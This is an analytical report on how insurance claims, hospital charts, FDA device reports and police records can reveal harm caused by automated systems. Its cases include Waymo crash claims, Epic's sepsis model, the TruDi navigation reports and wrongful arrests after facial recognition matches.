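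People's willingness to claim could bias the comparison in the other direction. Two drivers who scrape bumpers may settle in cash or do nothing, but someone hit by a Waymo knows that a wealthy company owns the car and that its cameras probably recorded the collision. If this makes people more likely to claim, Waymo's advantage in actual crashes would be larger than its advantage in claims.

Neither partner was neutral, since Waymo wants the public to trust its cars and Swiss Re hopes to insure more of them. When the partnership began, Waymo (2022) quoted a Swiss Re executive who described it as part of the insurer's work on "enabling insurance of autonomous vehicles". Swiss Re has some reason to estimate the risk accurately, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money on it, but readers cannot inspect its individual insurance claims.

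The claims evidence has also not kept up with the miles Waymo's cars have driven. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (June 2026), a paper on pricing insurance for driverless cars that move into new conditions, still relied on the 25.3-million-mile study. That study covers only about 15% of the 170.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of 2025.

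The IIHS study offers an independent check using crash reports instead of claims. Companies had filed these reports with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 under the Standing General Order. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, along with cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or there was no real crash. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. They counted a deployed airbag as sufficient reason to report a crash, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

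Waymo accounted for 89 of these more serious crashes, 64 of them with no human supervising. Over about 50 million driverless miles, its crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though on a small sample. IIHS counted crashes whoever caused them, which may explain why it found a smaller overall reduction than those in the claims study. Its filter depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. Still, crash counts and insurance claims both show an advantage for Waymo, so the advantage is unlikely to come only from how insurers assign blame.

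IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. Insurers also need more than crash rates to set prices. According to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026), NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs. A driverless car that crashes less often could still be expensive to repair, since even a minor impact can damage its sensors.

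Browning (2026) reports in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* that Waymo and Allianz Partners agreed to work together on insurance, claims handling and safety research, starting in Germany. In principle, they could match each claim to the car's own recording of the crash, but the announcement does not commit them to publishing the results.

### How insurers have covered and excluded AI losses

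No comparable study exists for chatbots and AI agents. Most insurance policies that could cover their mistakes do not mention AI. Insurers call this *silent coverage*, and Trout and colleagues estimate that it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. A claim under such a policy may involve AI without anyone labelling it as an AI claim.

Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes put the customer in hospital. The customer claims against the shop, which has *commercial general liability* insurance, the standard policy for injuries and damage that a business causes to others. The adjuster records a bodily injury from chemical fumes. Unless the claim form has a box for AI, an analyst who later searches the insurer's files for chatbot injuries will probably not find the claim.

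Since January 2026, insurers have had standard wording to exclude such claims. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes policy forms that much of the industry uses. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", says insurers had asked for tools to deal with the new risk. The broadest of ISO's three exclusions removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. According to the law firm Fenwick, it applies to injury or damage "arising out of, or attributable to, generative AI". The hospital bill in the example would probably fall within it.

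The exclusions are optional, and not every insurer has adopted them. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026), a lawyer said that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusions of their own. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of such filings.

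Excluding AI makes sense for insurers. They set their premiums before anyone knew what AI agents might do, and Trout and colleagues report that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. But an exclusion removes a source of evidence. If the hardware shop knows its policy excludes chatbots, it may never notify its insurer, and then no adjuster collects the hospital bills or asks for the chat log. The shop might pay the customer privately, and the only complete account of the injury could end up in a confidential settlement.

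The exclusion may also improve the record in one respect. To apply it, an insurer has to ask whether generative AI was involved, which it had little reason to do under silent coverage. Claims that policyholders file anyway may therefore be labelled more clearly, even when the insurer refuses to pay. The labels would be useful only if insurers kept and analysed those refusals.

Some insurers now sell dedicated AI cover, either as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate one. Trout and colleagues found separate policies with limits of up to $50 million, covering losses including those from false outputs, leaked data and copyright infringement. Claims under these policies should be easy to recognise as AI claims. But the policies are still expensive and narrow, and the companies that buy them may be unusually cautious or unusually exposed to AI risk, so their claims would be a poor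 guide to how often AI causes harm in general.

Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers exclude losses that start in the underlying model, because one defect in a large developer's model could affect thousands of customers at once. This would protect insurers from many related claims, but it would also discourage businesses from reporting the losses that could help a developer find the defect.

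### The case for pooling AI claims

Despite these gaps, Trout and colleagues argue that insurers are well placed to build the best collection of AI incident data. AI developers and deployers have detailed logs of failures in their own systems but know little about failures in anyone else's. Academic and non-profit databases cover more systems, but they depend on public information and lack the detail needed to price insurance. An insurer with many AI customers could have both detail and breadth. It could combine its claims with public reports and use decades of older claims over professional negligence and faulty products as a baseline.

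The claims record that Trout and colleagues propose would include the model and product version, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the causes and, where available, logs of what the system did. To measure exposure, insurers would also need to know how much each customer uses AI. Trout and colleagues suggest that model developers could supply this usage data from their telemetry, much as some drivers let their insurer track their mileage.

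Trout and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection, which is that insurers have historically refused to share data that might help them price a new kind of risk better than their rivals. An insurer that has paid for a hundred AI failures has valuable data, and sharing it would help competitors win its best customers. Claims records could therefore end up in several private collections, each only a little broader than a developer's own logs.

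They reply that AI changes so quickly that old data soon loses its value, so insurers gain less by keeping it to themselves. But this also weakens the case for a shared database. They acknowledge that claims can take a year or more to affect pricing and safety standards. If the data goes stale within months, the database would often describe systems that customers no longer use. Their stronger reply is that a record of how often a model makes things up need not reveal personal details or help an attacker, whereas a record of a cyberattack might do both.

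Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a larger AI insurance market. His co-authors include people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim. The proposal relies on more than insurers' goodwill, and concludes that governments will have to require disclosure of severe incidents because voluntary schemes are unlikely to persuade developers to share embarrassing near misses.

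### Pools that insurers already run

Motor insurers have partly overcome the problem by supplying claims and coverage data to the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS. Each record includes the car's vehicle identification number, which researchers can use to find its model and often its equipment. They can then compare claim rates for otherwise similar cars with and without a feature. HLDI publishes results by type of car, so insurers can learn which cars are costly without revealing what they charge their customers.

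The pool has produced findings that carmakers might not have publicized. HLDI studied BMW and Nissan cars with driver assistance in 2021, and IIHS later studied the same vehicles using crash records. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that the systems prevented crashes, and its president compared them to "power windows or heated seats". However, a car's identification number shows only that it had the system, not whether the driver had switched it on. A system that helped during the few miles when drivers used it could therefore appear to have no effect on the overall claim rate.

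Cyber insurers took longer to cooperate. They kept their incident data to themselves for years, even though a US law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, lets insurers pool claims data without breaching antitrust rules. Trout and colleagues blame competition for the delay. In 2021, after a surge in ransomware attacks had driven up premiums, several large insurers formed CyberAcuView, which combines its members' data and gives them the analysis. Heavy losses may have made cooperation more attractive, and laws requiring companies to disclose breaches had already made secrecy harder to maintain. The software makers whose products failed do not automatically receive the analysis.

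Medicine offers the clearest case of pooled claims changing practice. Under the Closed Claims Project, malpractice insurers gave the American Society of Anesthesiologists access to confidential claim files to study how patients came to harm. The society used the files to develop safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Anaesthetic deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment also contributed to the decline. An AI pool would at first lack two of the project's advantages. Doctors did not have to work out whether anaesthesia was involved before they could recognise an anaesthetic injury, and insurers could reward safer practice with lower premiums.

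An AI pool would also need an equivalent of the vehicle identification number. A claim would have to identify the model, its version and the product built around it, but the business making the claim may know only the product's name. Developers can change the model behind a product without renaming it, so even an accurate claim could be matched to the wrong system unless somebody had kept the logs.

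## Patient records and device reports in hospitals

Insurers often cannot match a claim to the software behind it. Hospitals can more easily link a patient's outcome to a prediction tool when the tool runs inside their electronic record system, because the same chart then holds the tool's scores and the patient's test results, treatments and diagnoses. Staff can later compare the tool's predictions with what happened to thousands of patients. US hospitals must also report some deaths and injuries involving medical devices, and many of those reports appear in a public database.

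### How Michigan tested a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis as it develops.

Epic Systems sells electronic record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using by 2021. Hundreds of hospitals adopted its sepsis model, which scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and can trigger an alert when the score is high. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

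Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model against their own hospital's charts. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. With an alert set at a score of 6 or higher, the stays divided like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
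| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had spotted most of the 843 cases it flagged themselves, and only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, but the Michigan researchers measured only 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

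Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The two sides defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when. The Michigan team used clinical criteria to define sepsis and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

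Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition. But hospitals want a sepsis alarm to warn them before doctors notice the problem, so Michigan's test was closer to what hospitals need to know.

Finding the problem with Epic's proprietary sepsis model required both its scores and Michigan's charts, which recorded which patients developed sepsis and when doctors began treating them. Epic could have used the charts only if the hospital had shared them. Outside researchers would have needed both the charts and the scores.

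A test at one hospital could not show how well the Epic sepsis model would work at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside evaluations of the model had produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A later study of several hospitals found that the model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

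### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version uses a different kind of model, trains on each hospital's own past patients and replaces the old definition of sepsis with a clinical one, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of Epic's model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so the developer's and hospitals' figures now roughly agree.

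The new version still needs checking at each hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have had to set its alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, on a scale of 0 to 100. At those settings, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case that developed within the next 12 hours. The study also excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan because those patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the scores at that stage.

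This first large independent test appeared more than three years after the release. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

Hospital charts can also omit illnesses that doctors missed. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If doctors missed a case and never treated it, the study counted the patient as not having sepsis and the model as correct if it had raised no alert.

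### When an alert changes the outcome

A useful alert changes the record that researchers use to judge it. If doctors treat a patient early because of an alert, the illness may never develop, and the alert will then look like a false alarm in the chart. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatments "confounding medical interventions".

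Here is an example with invented figures. Of 1,000 patients, 100 will become seriously ill unless doctors step in. A model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. Doctors give all 200 a preventive treatment, which works for half of the 60.

| | If doctors ignored the alerts | What the charts show |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who became ill | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Ill patients whom the model had flagged | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |

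The model prevented a serious illness in 30 people, yet it appears to have become much less accurate. A hospital that judged the model by the second column alone might switch it off.

Hospitals could avoid this problem by withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients, but that would deny some people a warning they need. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how much illness the alerts prevented and adding it back. For the share of flagged patients who would have become ill, the correction is:

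*true share = observed share − (change in the illness rate due to the alerts ÷ share of patients flagged)*

In the example, the alerts cut the illness rate from 10% to 7%, a change of −0.03, and the model flagged 20% of patients. The correction gives 0.15 − (−0.03 ÷ 0.2) = 0.30, which is the true share.

The −0.03 is hard to determine because no chart records an illness that treatment prevented. A hospital would have to estimate it from how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors now give it. The hospital would also have to allow for other differences between treated and untreated patients, and could never be sure it had found them all. Ansari and colleagues have shown that the method works in simulations, but it is limited to tools that make one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it would not suit a sepsis model that makes one every 15 minutes.

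With sepsis, the error can also go in the opposite direction. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and because these orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the alert can help create the diagnosis that seems to confirm it. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found no significant change in sepsis rates after hospitals switched to the new version. This suggests that the switch did not inflate diagnoses, but all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version, so the comparison does not show whether using alerts at all does.

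### From an injury to the FDA's database

Charts are well suited to measuring how often a tool is wrong. When a device may have hurt a particular patient, a separate reporting system applies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that meets the legal definition of a device. As FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out, a report travels like this:

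1. Hospital staff learn of a death or serious injury and suspect that a device contributed.
2. The hospital has ten working days to report it. A death goes to both the FDA and the manufacturer. A serious injury goes only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the hospital doesn't know who made the device.
3. The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report the death or injury to the FDA. This falls to five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports on that kind of event.
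4. The FDA adds the report to a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience.

Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary of their reports. Doctors' offices do not count as hospitals under these rules and have no such duties. Every deadline runs from the day the hospital or company becomes aware of the event, as in car crash reporting.

The rules are weaker for malfunctions. Manufacturers must report a malfunction if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions to anyone, but may do so voluntarily. If an AI tool fails to flag bleeding on a brain scan and a radiologist notices the bleeding in time, the hospital knows about the miss but has no duty to report it. The manufacturer may therefore never learn of a malfunction that it might have had to report.

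If the radiologist misses the bleeding too, the patient may suffer a serious injury that the hospital would have to report, but somebody has to suspect the software first. The chart will show that a doctor missed a diagnosis, and colleagues may blame fatigue or a difficult scan. Bad AI advice can also cause such mistakes. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

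Some faults would go undetected even if hospitals reported every injury. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of a tool that tells a healthy patient they have an 80% chance of a disease. That is not necessarily an error, because one in five such patients should turn out to be healthy. But if the tool gives 100 patients the same 80% and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong. The fault is visible only across the group, but the reporting system deals with one patient at a time. Similarly, a doctor who came across one of the 1,709 sepsis cases that Epic's model missed at Michigan would have had little reason to call it a malfunction, because no alarm catches everything.

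### What MAUDE contains about AI

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. Its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* warns that a report is not evidence that the device caused the harm, and that nobody can tell from these reports alone how common a problem is, because they are incomplete, sometimes wrong and lack data on exposure.

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices with reports filed between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 reports, 91% of which described malfunctions. Two products accounted for 594 of them: bioMérieux's machine for identifying microbes and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor. In the paper's own table, the four product categories with the most reports account for only 82% of the total, which does not support its statement that fewer than five devices produced more than 98%. A few products still clearly account for most of the reports, but as with Tesla's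 crash reports, this may mean only that their makers report more diligently.

Many of the reports were of little use. No report gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Both reports classified as deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither gave any indication that the device had contributed. In another case, HeartFlow's heart test wrongly gave a patient the all-clear, and the company traced the mistake to one of its analysts, not the software. By contrast, the only two reports on a hospital monitoring platform both described failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

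Device reports often don't show whether the AI contributed to the problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices. About 25% potentially involved the AI, and another 34.5% contained too little information to tell. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a separate analysis of 266 reports. Of these, 82% involved problems with acquiring the data the AI needed, and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Patients were harmed in 16%. Problems with how people used the devices were more common among these harmful events than among the rest, so a manufacturer that examined only its algorithm would miss much of the danger.

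Most AI devices do not appear in MAUDE. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 and found reports for only 52. An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar share, 5.2%.

A lack of reports is poor evidence of safety. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those had no matching entry in MAUDE or in the safety notices of 18 European countries. Either the companies found those faults another way, or the researchers' search missed the reports.

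A missed match is quite possible, because AI devices are hard to find in regulators' databases. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) looked at these databases around the world and found that most do not label devices that use AI. The FDA keeps a separate list, but its threshold for inclusion is unclear, and Ong and colleagues doubted that some devices belonged there. Researchers therefore have to match reports to devices by name or product code, and different methods give different totals.

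### Reports of injuries in sinus surgery

A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined what happened after AI was added to the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The device had been on sale for about three years when its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the device would use machine learning. Before the announcement, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

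At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to these reports. In most of the reports, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI had caused any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits.

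The jump from eight reports to at least 100 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the AI made operations more dangerous. Heavier use, the longer period or publicity could explain some of the rise, and several reports can describe the same incident. Sinus surgery can injure arteries even without AI. If TruDi showed an instrument in the wrong place, the fault could still lie in the tracking equipment or in how staff set it up.

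To find out, an investigator would need to know how many operations surgeons had performed with each version of the software. For each injury, the investigator would also need a record of what the screen showed and where the instrument actually was. MAUDE does not provide the number of operations, and its reports often lack that kind of detail about injuries. A court order keeps some of the evidence in the lawsuits from the public, including the surgeon's own records in one case.

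Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, mislabelled parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate any safety issue.

At least 16 other reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It blamed some of the other reports on how the data were displayed, but would not fully explain each case. Without the heart recordings, outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

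The FDA can ask companies for more evidence but has fewer specialists to examine it. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main unit for assessing such devices were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025.

### Note-writing tools and chatbots

Doctors also use AI that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device. US law excludes much administrative and record-keeping software from device regulation, generally including tools that turn a recorded consultation into a written note. General-purpose chatbots also usually fall outside the rules, because their developers do not market them for diagnosis or treatment. If one of these tools contributes to an injury, the device rules do not require the hospital to tell the developer.

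Errors in notes can be especially hard to trace. Suppose a patient tells a doctor that she is allergic to penicillin, but the software leaves this out of the note and the doctor signs it without noticing. Months later, another doctor reads the note and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. Her chart will contain a record of the reaction and a signed note that omits the allergy. Only the recording of the consultation could show that the software had dropped the allergy, and the hospital or the vendor may have deleted it by then.

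Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe some of the best evidence on advice from language models, from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. But in 118 visits, an existing risk was fully dealt with. A later randomised trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the tool.

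A developer with access to the logs could have found the 115 harmful recommendations, but would have needed the clinics' notes to learn that clinicians had acted on some of them. Neither the logs nor the notes would have shown how the patients fared. That took a trial that followed thousands of people, and most hospitals that adopt a chatbot will not run such a trial.

Patients also consult chatbots, but this appears in their charts only if someone asks and records the answer, as some clinicians now do in psychiatric notes.

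### Who should do the checking

Hospitals are often the first to see how an AI device performs on patients. Most AI devices reach the US market through an FDA route that requires them to be similar to an existing product but does not require clinical studies. In the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a researcher who studied recalls says the "vast majority" of recalled AI devices had not gone through clinical trials.

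In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. The two organizations asked hospitals to assess tools before adopting them, monitor them afterwards and report safety problems confidentially. The same month, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, but the request created no new duties for hospitals.

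A single test at purchase is not enough, because patients and products change. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the Veterans Health Administration whose alerts became less reliable over time, and a study in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. Yet *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the AI tools they use, and that such monitoring is rarely funded and even more rarely required.

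Hospitals say they do not have the staff for this work. The American Hospital Association has argued that small and rural hospitals in particular cannot support it and that vendors should do more of it. Hospitals have also resisted new reporting systems before. Citeline's *Hospitals Prefer Existing Mechanisms To Report Device Safety Issues, Says AHA* reports that, in an earlier debate about medical devices in general, the association urged the FDA to build on existing safety work and avoid a "potentially duplicative" structure.

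Even with enough staff, a small hospital would have too few cases to judge an alarm precisely. Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 patients a year and 3% of them develop sepsis. That gives it 60 cases for judging a sepsis alarm. If the alarm catches 36 of them, the best estimate is that it catches 60% of cases, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 48% to 72%. The alarm could get considerably worse without the hospital being able to tell. Pooling 600 cases from ten such hospitals would narrow the range to about 56–64%.

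Hospitals can combine results in this way without handing over patients' records. In the test of Epic's second version, each of the four health systems analysed its own data, and Wong and colleagues then combined the results. The FDA's Sentinel network, which monitors the safety of medicines, works similarly. Smaller hospitals would still need someone to do the analysis, and a company like Epic could help by building it into the record software they already use. But the hospitals should decide what counts as a missed case, because Epic's first model looked far more accurate when Epic chose the definition.

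## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition in police case files

Hospitals could test Epic's sepsis model because the same record held the model's scores and the patients' diagnoses. Police files often don't link a facial recognition match to the arrest that followed. An arrest report may not mention that the software led officers to the suspect, and the software's maker may never hear about the arrest.

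Facial recognition software compares a *probe image*, usually a still from a security camera, with a database of known faces, such as police mug shots, and returns a list of the most similar faces. According to The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), scientists have not agreed on what counts as a match, so different makers' products vary in how many candidates they return and how closely each must resemble the probe. If a list names ten different people, at least nine are wrong, and all ten are wrong if the culprit isn't in the database.

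### From a blurry image to a dropped charge

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reconstructs the case of Christopher Gatlin, whom police arrested after two men beat a security guard at a station near St. Louis:

1. *Search.* A detective uploaded a still from a blurry video. A hood and a surgical mask hid much of the attacker's face, although the program's manual called for high-quality images.
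2. *Candidates.* The program searched a database of more than 250,000 local mug shots and returned several names and photographs.
3. *Choice.* The detective pursued Gatlin, who was in the database because of earlier arrests but had no apparent connection to the scene.
4. *Line-up.* Eight months after the attack, police showed the guard six photographs. He had a brain injury from the beating and said he remembered very little. He first pointed to another man, but picked Gatlin after a detective encouraged him to picture the two men in a stocking cap.
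5. *Arrest and charge.* Police arrested Gatlin five days later. Their complaint said only that he "has been identified". He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release.
6. *Dismissal.* In February 2024 a judge watched body-camera video of the line-up and excluded the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

A software maker can see the first two steps at most. If police run the program on their own computers, it may see neither. Clearview AI, which compares probe images with its own collection of billions of photographs from the web, is better placed to log searches and results. But it would not normally learn which candidate a detective chose, what a witness said or why prosecutors dropped a case, unless somebody told it or sued.

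Clearview's contracts with several police departments bar them from using its results as admissible evidence or in any court filing. This could discourage officers from treating a result as proof, but it also gives them a reason to leave the software out of the court record, which may make outcomes harder to trace.

The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but a researcher at New York University told the Post that nobody had independently tested its accuracy in ordinary police work, where images are poor and an officer picks from a list. Such a test would need to compare searches with the outcomes in police and court files.

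### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The state's software had returned hundreds of possible matches to the thief on the security video, and a trained examiner mistakenly picked Williams. In a 2023 deposition for his lawsuit, she said she had "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips.

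The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, describes the suit in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Williams alleged that a detective had misled the magistrate by omitting information from the warrant application, and that the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time. In June 2024 Detroit settled for $300,000 without admitting liability.

The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), also requires new records and limits on searches:

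- Police may use the software only to investigate first-degree home invasion and certain violent crimes, so they could no longer run a search for a shoplifter.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead.
- Officers must attach a report on the lead to any warrant request for that person. The paperwork must include the probe image before and after any editing, list anything that makes the result less reliable, and give the number of other pictures of the person in the database.
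- If prosecutors bring charges, police must give them these reports, even if officers used the software only early in the investigation.
- Officers need independent evidence for an arrest. A match is not enough, even when a witness has also picked the person from a line-up.
- Each week, police must tell a civilian board how many searches they ran, how many produced leads and how many did not.

These weekly figures can show how often a search produces a lead, but not how often the lead is wrong. A public annual report must cover relevant lawsuits and the number of cases in which the technology helped. The policy does not specifically require the report to cover dropped charges or mistaken matches, although the police could include them. The police must keep search logs for at least one year, but the case against Gatlin lasted more than two years, so a log kept only for the minimum period would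 have been gone before it ended.

The settlement also required Detroit to audit arrests and warrants since February 2017 that followed a facial recognition lead. Where auditors found no independent evidence, police had to notify the prosecutor. ACLU (2024) notes that prosecutors might then tell the defence, but the prosecutor's office was not a party to the settlement. The audit did not have to establish whether police had the right person.

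### What the Washington Post found in police records

For its 2025 review, the Post looked for this kind of problem across the country. Reporters identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, and 40 shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to confirm the match. Fifteen of the other 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime.

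The 15 departments are 65% of those with usable records, and departments with usable records may not be typical of the rest. The figure counts departments rather than arrests, so a single case could put a department among the 15. An arrest without independent evidence also does not necessarily mean that police had the wrong person. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests. One person pleaded guilty, and the other three cases were still open when the Post published its findings. The local prosecutor defended officers' right to use "common sense" in identifying suspects.

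Florence police also arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to think that the detective would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing.

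### Fourteen known cases, or sixteen

Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists 14 people whom US police wrongfully arrested after false facial recognition matches. Three of the arrests were in 2025. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Police in Orlando arrested Beau Burgess. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, and she spent six months in jail.

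Lipps is suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, 2026).

The total depends on what counts as a facial recognition error. In 2024 Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The bank had sent footage of the wrong customer, Vernau, who was cashing a legitimate cheque, and the software correctly identified him. The software's maker would have found nothing wrong with the match if it had checked the search. The Post counts his arrest among those linked to facial recognition, while Yu and Wessler do not. Adding Vernau and Osorio brings the total to 16.

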